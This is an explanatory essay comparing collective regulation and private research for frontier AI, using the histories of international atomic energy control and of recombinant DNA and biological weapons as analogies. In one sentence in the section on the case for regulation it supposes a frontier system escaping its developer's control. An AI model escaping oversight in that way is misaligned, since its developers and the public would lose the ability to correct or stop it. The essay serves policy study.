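# Collective regulation of advanced AI or private research: the arguments and the analogies

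## What collective regulation would mean, and who builds advanced AI now

Collective regulation of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) means giving a formal institution, usually one that several states create, authority over how people develop the most capable AI systems. That institution might inspect laboratories, grant or refuse permission to build a system, own the research outright, or enforce a ban on some of it. The alternative is private research, in which companies and independent researchers direct the work under ordinary law and their own safety rules. Scientists and governments have faced a similar choice over atomic energy, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, and both sides of the AI debate draw heavily on those cases.

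The argument concerns frontier AI, which is a small part of the field. The term means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, so the systems it covers change as the technology advances. Some proposals are narrower and concern only superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost all intellectual work, which nobody has yet built.

### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the strengths of these connections (the "weights" or parameters) to improve the model's output. Developers don't write the model's abilities by hand, and they often learn what it can do only after training it.

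The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into stages. Developers first collect and clean the training data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months to train the model on billions or trillions of examples. This produces a base model with broad knowledge but no particular purpose. In post-training, developers refine the model, partly by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. This stage takes less computing power but a great deal of human labour. They then connect the model to other software, such as a chat window, web access, or a filter that blocks harmful requests. Finally, they deploy, monitor and update the system.

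Pre-training is the stage a regulator could most easily detect, because it needs so much computing power. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. But since the start of 2025, more of the improvement has come from post-training and from letting models compute for longer while they answer than from larger models alone. A rule based only on the size of the pre-training run therefore misses a growing part of what makes a model capable.

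A developer with a finished model can keep the weights and sell access to the model, or publish the weights. A model with published weights is called an open-weight model. Anyone with the hardware can run and alter it, users can remove its safeguards more easily, and nobody can recall it. The developer can also release nothing and use the model only inside the company, for example to work on the code for its successor. Outsiders know least about this internal use.

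### Who builds frontier models, and what they still decide

Three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have a clear lead in advanced AI, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an August 2026 article from the Center for American Progress, a progressive policy institute. The article also lists Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft among the frontier developers, along with the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Computing power is also concentrated. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a United Nations scientific panel's estimate that the United States holds about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%.

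These companies still choose which models to train, on what data and at what scale. They also largely decide which dangers to test for, how much protection is enough, and what their own staff may do with a model before anyone outside the company has seen it.

Release is now a partial exception in the United States. President Trump's executive order of June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), told officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their strongest models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order states that nothing in the section on this framework authorises mandatory licensing, which would bar anyone from building or releasing a system without an authority's prior permission. Ten days later the Commerce Department placed export controls on two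 Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and the public lost access to them. On June 26 OpenAI restricted a new model at the administration's request, and hours later Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) describes these events as part of an unprecedented government vetting. The Center for American Progress regards the whole sequence as de facto licensing.

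It is hard to judge how far this control extends, because the administration had not published the framework by October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unclear. (Conner also wrote the Center's article, so the two are one critic's view.) Sources who described the document for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said that it covers only closed models and that officials had encouraged companies to hand over models as close to public release as possible. If so, review begins after the decisions about training have been made. The framework would restrict employees' access during the 30 days, so it would affect internal use only briefly and late.

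### From company rules to prohibition

The lightest arrangement is for companies to bind themselves. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is among the most detailed, and its history shows the weakness of this arrangement, which is that a company can change the rules it sets for itself. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that approach. It now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not commit to doing the latter on its own. The policy has gone through nine versions in under three years, though some of the changes may well be improvements.

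Laws limit that freedom to different degrees. California, New York and Illinois require transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). None of these duties requires a company to ask permission. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sketches how national rules might tighten in stages. A company would first notify the government of a large training run, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually need approval before starting. He would apply the rules to runs above a compute threshold, commonly 10<sup>26</sup> operations at the time, because officials can know how much compute a run will use in advance. The American order instead uses a classified test of a model's hacking ability, which measures the danger more directly but can't be run until there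 is a working model.

An international agency would add a layer of regulation above national law. Proposals usually follow the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Belfield's version would align national rules and monitor compliance, and a companion agreement on chips would shut out countries that refused. Companies would still do the research.

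In a joint laboratory, private companies would not build advanced AI alone, if they built it at all. Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies that would carry out frontier training runs at secured sites. This would end the race among the members, in which each developer gains by moving faster and giving up some safety. It would not by itself restrain rivals outside the partnership.

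Prohibition by treaty is the strictest form of collective regulation. It can be a moratorium, which is an agreed and usually temporary halt, or relinquishment, which means giving up a line of research for good. A ban needs a definition that inspectors can apply, and Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, doubts that one exists for recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the work of building its successors. He asks whether it would count if engineers used a coding agent to improve a training pipeline. Lorica says he is wary of new regulation, but the question is fair. Anthropic's policy offers one answer, setting a threshold at the point where models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or where AI progress has doubled in speed and automation is a plausible cause. The first criterion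 might work in a treaty, but the second requires a judgement about causes, which Anthropic currently makes about itself.

### One state or several

A national licence and an international one could impose identical conditions but differ in whom they reach and who has a say in the rules. The American framework works because companies want to stay on good terms with the US government. "China doesn't care about that," a source says in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). A single state can put pressure on other countries by withholding something they need, as the United States does with advanced chips, but this gives them no voice in the rules.

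Even among allies, it matters who has that voice. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before Britain's AI Security Institute tested them. British testers would then have to wait for a foreign government before examining products that people in Britain will use. But a single state can act quickly. The Commerce Department needed no treaty to restrict Anthropic's models, whereas a body with many members has to negotiate before it can act.

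The European Union falls somewhere between the two. Its member states share one AI law, but that law governs their own market and not development everywhere. There is no worldwide equivalent. The United Nations brought all 193 member states together in Geneva in July 2026 for a first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but that is a discussion forum with no power to inspect or license anyone.

### The case for a body and the case against

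Supporters of collective regulation argue that developers have too little reason to be careful. If a frontier system helps someone make a pathogen, or escapes its developer's control, most of the victims will have had no part in the decision to build it and no share in the profits. A careful developer also can't solve the problem by stopping on its own. Anthropic argues that if one company paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and that the best remedy is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers. This argument serves Anthropic's interest in continuing to develop AI, but it could still be right.

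Opponents doubt that a collective body would work, and some worry more about the power it would have if it did. A capable state that stayed out or cheated could get ahead of the cautious ones. Rules could also delay useful research or go out of date. The American Enterprise Institute prefers mandatory transparency because, it argues, AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, asks for light regulation that does not sacrifice innovation. The Center for American Progress worries about abuse of power, and imagines a president who gives one party's national committee early access to a new model and secretly denies it to the other. The Center still wants Congress to regulate, with review by the courts. Its worry would also apply to an international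 authority, perhaps more strongly if no court stood above it.

Neither camp can simply wait for conclusive evidence, because by then the damage may have begun, but early rules may be useless or harmful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma".

### Five questions for a historical analogy

With so little direct evidence, people on both sides reason from earlier technologies. Vermeer (2024) compared nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND. He concluded that the right model depends on what AI turns out to be. If it is very dangerous, expensive to acquire and dependent on physical assets that governments can monitor, something like the nuclear regime may suit it. If it is dangerous but easy to obtain, genetic engineering is the closer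 guide. Most of the questions in the following test come from the differences he lists between the technologies. The question about what is lost through restraint comes from the problem of the lone developer who pauses.

1. Is there a scarce input that an authority can control? Vermeer found that effective regimes concentrate on physical assets, because knowledge is much harder to govern. Advanced chips look promising here. Belfield notes that many steps in their supply chain have only one to three companies, against 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the goods that nuclear exporters control. Behind the frontier the scarcity matters less, since developers can cheaply train a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

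2. Can outsiders detect the activity? Verification means checking, by means other than trust, that a party keeps an agreement, and without it each side has to guess. A data centre that draws as much electricity as a city is hard to hide. A better training method is not.

3. How many developers are there, and are they states or firms? A few parties can bargain and watch one another more easily than hundreds can. Belfield thought that regulators could concentrate on five to ten companies. But firms do not sign treaties, so an agreement about private research holds only if each government can control the companies on its territory.

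4. Do the parties agree on the danger? They may all want rules and still want them for different reasons. In the consultations before the Geneva dialogue, governments alone ranked building up countries' capacity to use AI first, while most other groups put safety at the top.

5. What does restraint cost them? States give up a weapon more readily if they never expected much from it. Frontier AI is harder to forgo because the same model may find new medicines and new ways to break into a power grid. The cost is also uneven. A halt takes away the leader's advantage and may give a follower time to catch up, so two governments that agree entirely about the danger can still disagree about whether to stop.

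## 1939 to the present: International control of atomic energy

Physicists made the first attempt to control atomic research, without the backing of any institution. In the early 1930s Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled from Germany to England, realised that a neutron striking an atomic nucleus might release two more, which could strike other nuclei and start a chain reaction that could release enormous energy. He patented the idea in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. Katja Grace later studied the episode for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), she could not establish whether Szilard wanted to hide the idea or bring it to the military's attention, but the patent did neither. The historian Alex Wellerstein told Grace, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, that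 Szilard mainly hoped to interest the British authorities. They had little reason to be interested, since nobody had yet found a reaction that would do what the patent described.

When news of fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei by neutrons, reached New York in January 1939, Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep further results quiet. Fermi answered "Nuts!", according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976). Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down an unlikely danger and Szilard by assuming it was real until someone showed otherwise. By mid-March the Columbia group had estimated that each fission released about two neutrons, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. Fermi then went along with the majority and asked the *Physical Review* to hold the group's papers.

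Szilard's friends proposed that scientists submit papers to journals as usual, so that nobody lost credit for a discovery, but that editors delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists agreed, and so did Niels Bohr of Denmark, though he doubted that the plan would work. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused. According to Weart, the French thought a bomb was many years away, Joliot disliked secrecy on principle, and the team needed to publish first to win funding for work on nuclear power. They also couldn't believe that everyone would keep to a pact which, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the American government's 1945 account of the bomb project, gives the narrower reason that one American letter had already appeared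 in print.

The French published, and in Grace's judgement their paper led several powers to start weapons programmes. The secrecy campaign continued, and in April 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit proposed a committee to control publication in American journals. Self-censorship soon became fairly complete. Scientists withheld several findings, including that carbon could serve in a reactor, that reactors could make plutonium, and that enough of the rare isotope uranium-235 could be isolated for a bomb. Grace concluded that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, though it fell far behind for other reasons anyway. Wellerstein thinks the campaign mattered more than Szilard and Einstein's famous 1939 letter to President Roosevelt, because the habit of reviewing papers grew into the secrecy system of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. The voluntary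 pact failed when one capable laboratory stayed out, and secrecy lasted once it was run by governments at war, which were by then using it to build the weapon.

### Why the 1946 report rejected inspection alone

Secrecy could only delay other countries' development of the bomb. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior American science officials, advised that others could catch up within four years, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), which studies the period for its relevance to AI. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, about a year later than they had estimated. Bush and Conant wanted free exchange of scientific information and international inspection. Bohr had already urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project and open negotiations before anyone used the bomb.

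In January 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson gave the problem of international control to five consultants. David Lilienthal, head of a public power corporation, chaired the group, and J. Robert Oppenheimer was its physicist. The group produced what is usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

The popular proposal at the time was to outlaw the bomb and send inspectors to check for violations. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) started from that idea in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* but unanimously gave it up, mainly because producing fuel for power stations involves many of the same steps as producing bombs, so an inspector who finds a uranium mine or a reactor learns little about what its owner intends.

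Inspectors would therefore have to watch every stage from the mine to the weapon, along every possible route. They would need to know as much as the operators, in a field where methods were changing, because they could hardly look for a factory that worked on a principle unknown to them. The consultants cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single plant separating uranium-235 by diffusion. Inspectors would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of where scientists worked. The consultants doubted that good people would take such dreary jobs, and expected so many prying foreigners to cause trouble in any country, including the United States. They worried most about rivalry. If every state could lawfully do dangerous work, each would suspect the others of cheating, and that suspicion would give it a motive to cheat too.

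The consultants proposed changing what counted as a violation. An international Atomic Development Authority would own the world's uranium and run every plant that could make bomb material. It would be illegal for anyone else to open a uranium mine, whatever the purpose, so other states could treat such a mine as a warning without waiting to learn where the ore went. The plan depended on uranium being the only natural substance that could sustain a chain reaction, and on rich deposits being rare. The consultants admitted that the problem would have been far harder if clay or iron had worked as well.

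The Authority would also carry out research, including on explosives. This would keep its knowledge current and give able scientists better work than policing.

States and companies could keep everything the consultants considered safe. The consultants classed an activity as dangerous if it helped to supply raw material, to produce plutonium or uranium-235 in quantity, or to make weapons. They considered medical tracers and small research reactors safe, along with power reactors that ran under some supervision on "denatured" fuel, meaning fuel in a form unsuitable for bombs. They thought that a state which diverted the fuel from one such reactor might need two or three years to make a few weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe say that denaturing is not technically possible. That is right for plutonium but too strong for uranium, because uranium diluted with its common isotope can't be used in a bomb until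 someone enriches it again. The consultants had warned that the line between safe and dangerous would need constant revision, but they were wrong from the start to count denatured plutonium as safe.

The consultants also planned for the system's collapse. The Authority would spread its plants among many countries so that no state would be left with most of them. The consultants said much less about the transition to international control, during which the United States could go on making bombs until some later, unspecified stage. Acheson's committee calculated that the information released during the first talks might cut as much as a year from the five a well-equipped rival would otherwise need to make a bomb.

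### Baruch's terms and the Soviet answer

President Truman gave the negotiation to Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress and conservatives trusted. Baruch presented his proposal, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), in a speech to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. He kept the international authority but insisted on punishment for violations. The treaty would fix penalties for illegally holding a bomb or bomb material, seizing one of the Authority's plants, obstructing its work, or running a dangerous project without its licence. No permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator. Baruch argued that a state that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, and that a long debate could use up the warning time.

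Zaidi and Dafoe find two further changes. Baruch left more mining and refining to private industry, and he wanted a survey of uranium resources as a first step. The survey would have disadvantaged the Soviet Union more than the United States. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, pointed out that Moscow had only two advantages in bargaining, which were American ignorance of Soviet scientific progress and of Soviet uranium. Washington was asking for both kinds of information while it kept its bombs, and it could still walk away afterwards.

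Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later by proposing a ban on atomic weapons. According to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report from that June, states would renounce the weapons, destroy their stocks within three months, and pass laws with severe penalties within six, leaving each government to punish violators on its own territory. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* reports that Gromyko would consider enforcement measures only after the ban took effect. He also insisted on keeping the veto. The Americans wanted working controls before they disarmed, but the Soviet Union would not accept the American controls while the United States remained armed.

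The UN Atomic Energy Commission adopted a report containing Baruch's principles on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The Department of Energy dates the vote to 31 December, and Zaidi and Dafoe place it in the Security Council, but Kihss was reporting on the commission's meeting of 30 December. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it, and the plan was effectively dead by early 1947.

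### Why it failed

At the time, the veto looked like the obstacle. Kihss called it the only major point of disagreement. Gromyko had accepted that inspectors could make some decisions by majority vote, so a compromise on punishment might have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that the veto was worth fighting over, because the only serious sanction against a great power that broke the treaty would have been the threat of war, and a voting rule would not have made that threat much easier to carry out.

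Soviet documents give a bleaker picture. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables in which the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, proposed adding international inspection to the Soviet position because the Americans were criticising its absence. Stalin approved. But in August 1945 he had launched a crash programme to build a bomb, and nothing in the cables suggests that he meant to stop it. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. This is a participant's late recollection, but it fits what Stalin was doing in 1946.

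The second half of Gromyko's remark was also fair. Many American officials wanted the bomb to offset the much larger Soviet army in Europe. They expected the American monopoly to last for years, partly because General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, believed that the Soviet Union lacked good uranium. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the administration had lost whatever hope it had in the plan and was negotiating for propaganda purposes.

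Even if both governments had been sincere and the plan better drafted, inspectors with enough access to reassure Washington would also have learned where the Soviet plants were, and so what to bomb. The Soviets had reason to fear this, since some American generals and writers were calling for a preventive attack. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each strong enough to produce it. They think only very different circumstances would have helped, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or two sides of roughly equal strength. Their account relies mostly on American sources, as they acknowledge, and one case can't settle how much each cause contributed. But the case does count against the idea that a more tactful negotiator than Baruch would have succeeded.

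The combined arsenals grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

### From ownership to inspection

The next American proposal was much less ambitious. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953, President Eisenhower suggested that the nuclear powers contribute uranium and other material to an international agency, which would put it to peaceful use. The International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957. It never became the large bank of material that Eisenhower had described, and it did not own the world's mines or enrichment plants, so the dangerous activities stayed with states. The agency promoted nuclear technology and carried out inspections, which the consultants of 1946 had thought inadequate by themselves.

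Promoting nuclear power also spread the means of making weapons. Canada supplied India with a research reactor in the 1950s, and the United States supplied heavy water for it, on India's promise of peaceful use. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in that reactor.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, made inspection a duty for most states. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts safeguards on all its nuclear material. In return, it may develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and the five undertake to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. A member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events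 have endangered its supreme interests.

This bargain is unequal, and the states without nuclear weapons have complained ever since that the five have not kept their side of it. But it avoided the deadlock of 1946, because no nuclear power had to disarm before the system could start. Almost every state has joined, though India, Pakistan and Israel never did.

### How safeguards work

Safeguards resemble a financial audit, with nuclear material in place of money. In a state without nuclear weapons the process runs roughly as follows.

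1. The state sets up its own accounting system, gives the agency the design of each nuclear facility, and declares how much material is there.
2. The agency checks the design against the building, and chooses the points at which to measure material as it enters, moves and leaves.
3. Inspectors compare the operator's books with the state's reports. They count and weigh items, and send samples to laboratories.
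4. Seals and cameras cover the time between visits, so that inspectors need not measure everything again.
5. The agency calculates the "material unaccounted for", which is the opening stock plus additions, minus removals and the closing stock. It then asks whether measurement error can explain the difference.
6. If serious questions remain, the director general reports to the agency's Board of Governors, on which 35 states sit. The board can find the state in non-compliance and refer it to the Security Council.

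The agency bases its technical goals on the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material with which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. The figures allow for material lost in manufacture.

| Material | Significant quantity | Aim for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, separated from spent fuel | 8 kg | within one month |
| Plutonium still in spent fuel | 8 kg | within three months |
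| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | within one month |
| Low-enriched uranium (below 20%) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | within one year |

Critics consider these amounts too high, because the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium and a skilled designer could use less. The agency estimates that a prepared state could turn plutonium metal into weapon parts in seven to ten days, much less than the one-month detection goal.

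Accounting works best on things that inspectors can count, such as sealed fuel rods. It works much less well in a large plant that handles plutonium in solution. If such a plant separates 8,000 kg a year, a measurement uncertainty of 1% amounts to 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The agency responds with more frequent measurements, cameras and a continuous presence, but the size of the uncertainty supports the consultants' earlier doubt about inspecting a dangerous plant that someone else owns.

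### The record

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. There are nine today, the original five plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory. Kennedy was describing a world without an effective agreement, so the gap between his forecast and the outcome is some evidence for the treaty, but it can't show how much of the restraint the treaty caused.

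Iraq exposed the largest gap in the early safeguards. The country belonged to the treaty, and inspectors regularly checked its declared material at the Tuwaitha research centre. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers from the Security Council found a large secret effort to enrich uranium, part of it at Tuwaitha itself. Routine inspections had covered only what Iraq declared, and the agency had made little use of its right to ask for more.

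In 1997, the members of the International Atomic Energy Agency approved the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement. States that accept it must also report activities such as uranium mining, the manufacture of enrichment equipment, and fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, usually on 24 hours' notice, and take surface and soil samples that may reveal traces of undeclared work. More than 140 states now apply the protocol. A state that wants to hide something can decline to join, although refusing draws attention.

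In North Korea the agency detected the problem but could not fix it. The country declared in 1992 that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but sample analysis indicated that it had done so several times. The agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites, and North Korea refused. The board referred the matter to the Security Council, which called for cooperation but imposed no sanctions. A 1994 agreement with the United States froze the known plutonium programme for eight years. When that agreement collapsed, North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003, and tested a bomb in 2006. China and Russia later supported sanctions, but by then North Korea had the weapon.

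The agency's longest dispute is with Iran. An opposition group revealed undeclared nuclear sites in 2002, and the board found Iran in non-compliance in 2005. Under a 2015 agreement with six powers, Iran limited enrichment to 3.67%, kept no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium, and accepted unusually close monitoring. The agency repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to those limits, but the United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. It later raised enrichment to 60%, stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and removed cameras.

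By June 2025 the agency estimated that Iran held about 441 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. This stockpile contained roughly 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities, though Iran would have had to enrich it further for a standard weapon design. On 12 June the board again found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The attacks damaged Iran's enrichment plants, but Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency, which entered 2026 unable to verify where the stockpile was.

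The 2015 agreement with Iran included a narrow version of Baruch's rule against vetoes on punishment. If a party complained of serious violations, United Nations sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so no permanent member could block their return with a veto. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions formally returned in September. Russia and China rejected the result as invalid, and the procedure could not make them enforce the sanctions.

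Much of the agency's checking has been good. It caught North Korea's false declaration, verified the end of South Africa's programme, and reported in March 2003 that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. It was right about Iraq, but the United States and its allies invaded that month. The agency has no army and no power to impose sanctions, so its findings matter only as far as governments act on them. Its inspectors are also not to blame for the bombs of India, Pakistan and Israel, because those countries never gave them access to all their nuclear facilities.

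It is hard to tell how much safeguards contributed to states' decisions not to build nuclear weapons, because there were other reasons for restraint. West Germany and Japan had American protection, Washington pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop weapons work, and suppliers refused to sell sensitive equipment. Many other states may never have wanted a bomb enough to pay for one. Safeguards probably helped most where governments were already willing to hold back but needed proof that a neighbour was doing the same. Argentina and Brazil, which had both run secret enrichment programmes, set up a joint inspectorate in 1991 and then accepted International Atomic Energy Agency inspections of all their nuclear material. Their willingness followed the return of civilian government in both countries and did not come from the inspections, which gave each side a way to check the other.

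## 1972 to the present: Genetic engineering and biological weapons

In the 1970s molecular biologists asked other laboratories to exercise voluntary restraint, as Szilard had in 1939, and this time the laboratories agreed. In 1972 Paul Berg's group at Stanford University made recombinant DNA by joining DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. Berg had planned to put the combined DNA into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but he postponed the experiment after colleagues warned that the bacteria might carry tumour genes into people. A year later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer developed a much simpler way to make bacteria copy foreign genes, which made such experiments feasible for many laboratories.

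Worried scientists took the matter to the National Academy of Sciences, which asked Berg to chair an eleven-member committee that included Cohen and Boyer. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which became known as the Berg letter, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria or in other viruses. The committee also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the next year. Its members admitted they were relying on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk".

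Many scientists protested the moratorium, but all of them observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. They probably complied partly because the committee's members were giving up their own experiments and everyone could expect a decision within months. Public agencies also paid for most of the work, and nobody needed the results to win a war.

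### Containment matched to risk

In February 1975 about 150 scientists, and some lawyers and journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether the pause should end. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reported agreement that most of the work should go ahead with safeguards. It recommended that scientists plan containment as part of each experiment and match its strength to the estimated risk.

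They could use two kinds of barrier. Physical containment keeps an organism inside the laboratory. Biological containment uses weakened bacteria that can't survive outside the laboratory, and carriers of DNA (vectors) that can't move into other hosts, so that an organism that escapes soon dies. The two complement each other, so a laboratory that used weaker bacteria could relax some of its physical precautions.

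| Estimated risk | Example | Physical precautions | Bacteria and vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | No special requirement |
| Low | Joining DNA from species that do not normally swap genes | Restricted entry, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols | Existing ones, until safer ones become available |
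| Moderate | Putting random fragments of primate DNA into bacteria | Gloves, filters on vacuum lines, lower air pressure than outside | Clearly less able to multiply outside the laboratory |
| High | Extending the drug resistance of a virulent human pathogen | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste | Rigorously tested, with growth confined to the laboratory |

The participants agreed to keep deferring some experiments that fell outside the scale: work with DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, work with toxin genes, and cultures of more than ten litres that could make harmful products. Berg and colleagues conceded that estimates of risk would be "difficult and intuitive at first", and wanted to start with strict standards that could be relaxed in light of later evidence.

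The NIH turned this scheme into guidelines in June 1976, with four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment. A researcher classified the proposed experiment, a committee at the university checked the classification and the laboratory, and the NIH could withhold the grant. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which the NIH had set up after the Berg letter, advised on the rules, new host bacteria and difficult cases. Almost all its members were scientists at first, and the government later added more members of the public.

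The guidelines bound only recipients of federal money, so private companies did not have to follow them. One such company was Genentech, the first built on the new method, which Boyer had helped to found two months before the guidelines appeared. In 1977 and 1978 Congress considered several bills to extend them to private companies but passed none, partly because scientists lobbied against the bills. Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the guidelines binding on every laboratory in the city. Elsewhere companies mostly complied voluntarily, and they had reason to, since an accident would have led to lawsuits and probably a statute.

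Even researchers bound by the rules faced competitive pressure to break them. In 1977 a university team in San Francisco, racing to clone the rat insulin gene, used a vector that the NIH had not yet certified. The team later said it had destroyed the clones.

The NIH began to relax the guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments no longer needed federal approval. Specialists in infectious disease had concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was too weak to cause an epidemic, even with foreign genes in it. Government scientists put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and found that in this form it infected mice far less readily than the virus itself. After years of work, there was also no known case of illness from recombinant DNA. The NIH faced commercial pressure too, especially after Genentech's scientists produced human insulin in bacteria in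 1978, and it was promoting the research it regulated. But the evidence for relaxing the rules was good, and the agency could act on it quickly because it was amending guidelines, not a law or treaty.

### A ban on biological weapons without inspectors

The organisers of Asilomar kept biological weapons off the agenda. A month after the meeting, the Biological Weapons Convention took effect, banning the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons. It allows states to keep dangerous microbes for peaceful purposes, so whether a culture is legal depends on what its owner intends to do with it. The treaty set up no inspectorate. A state that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation.

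The Soviet Union had helped write the treaty but violated it on an enormous scale. In the early 1970s its leaders created Biopreparat, a network of institutes that posed as a civilian drug industry and employed tens of thousands of people at its height. Some of its scientists used genetic engineering to make plague and anthrax bacteria resistant to antibiotics, which was close to the first kind of experiment that Berg's committee had asked everyone to defer. In April 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores, killing at least 66 people, and the authorities blamed tainted meat. Western governments had suspicions but learned the size of the programme only when one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

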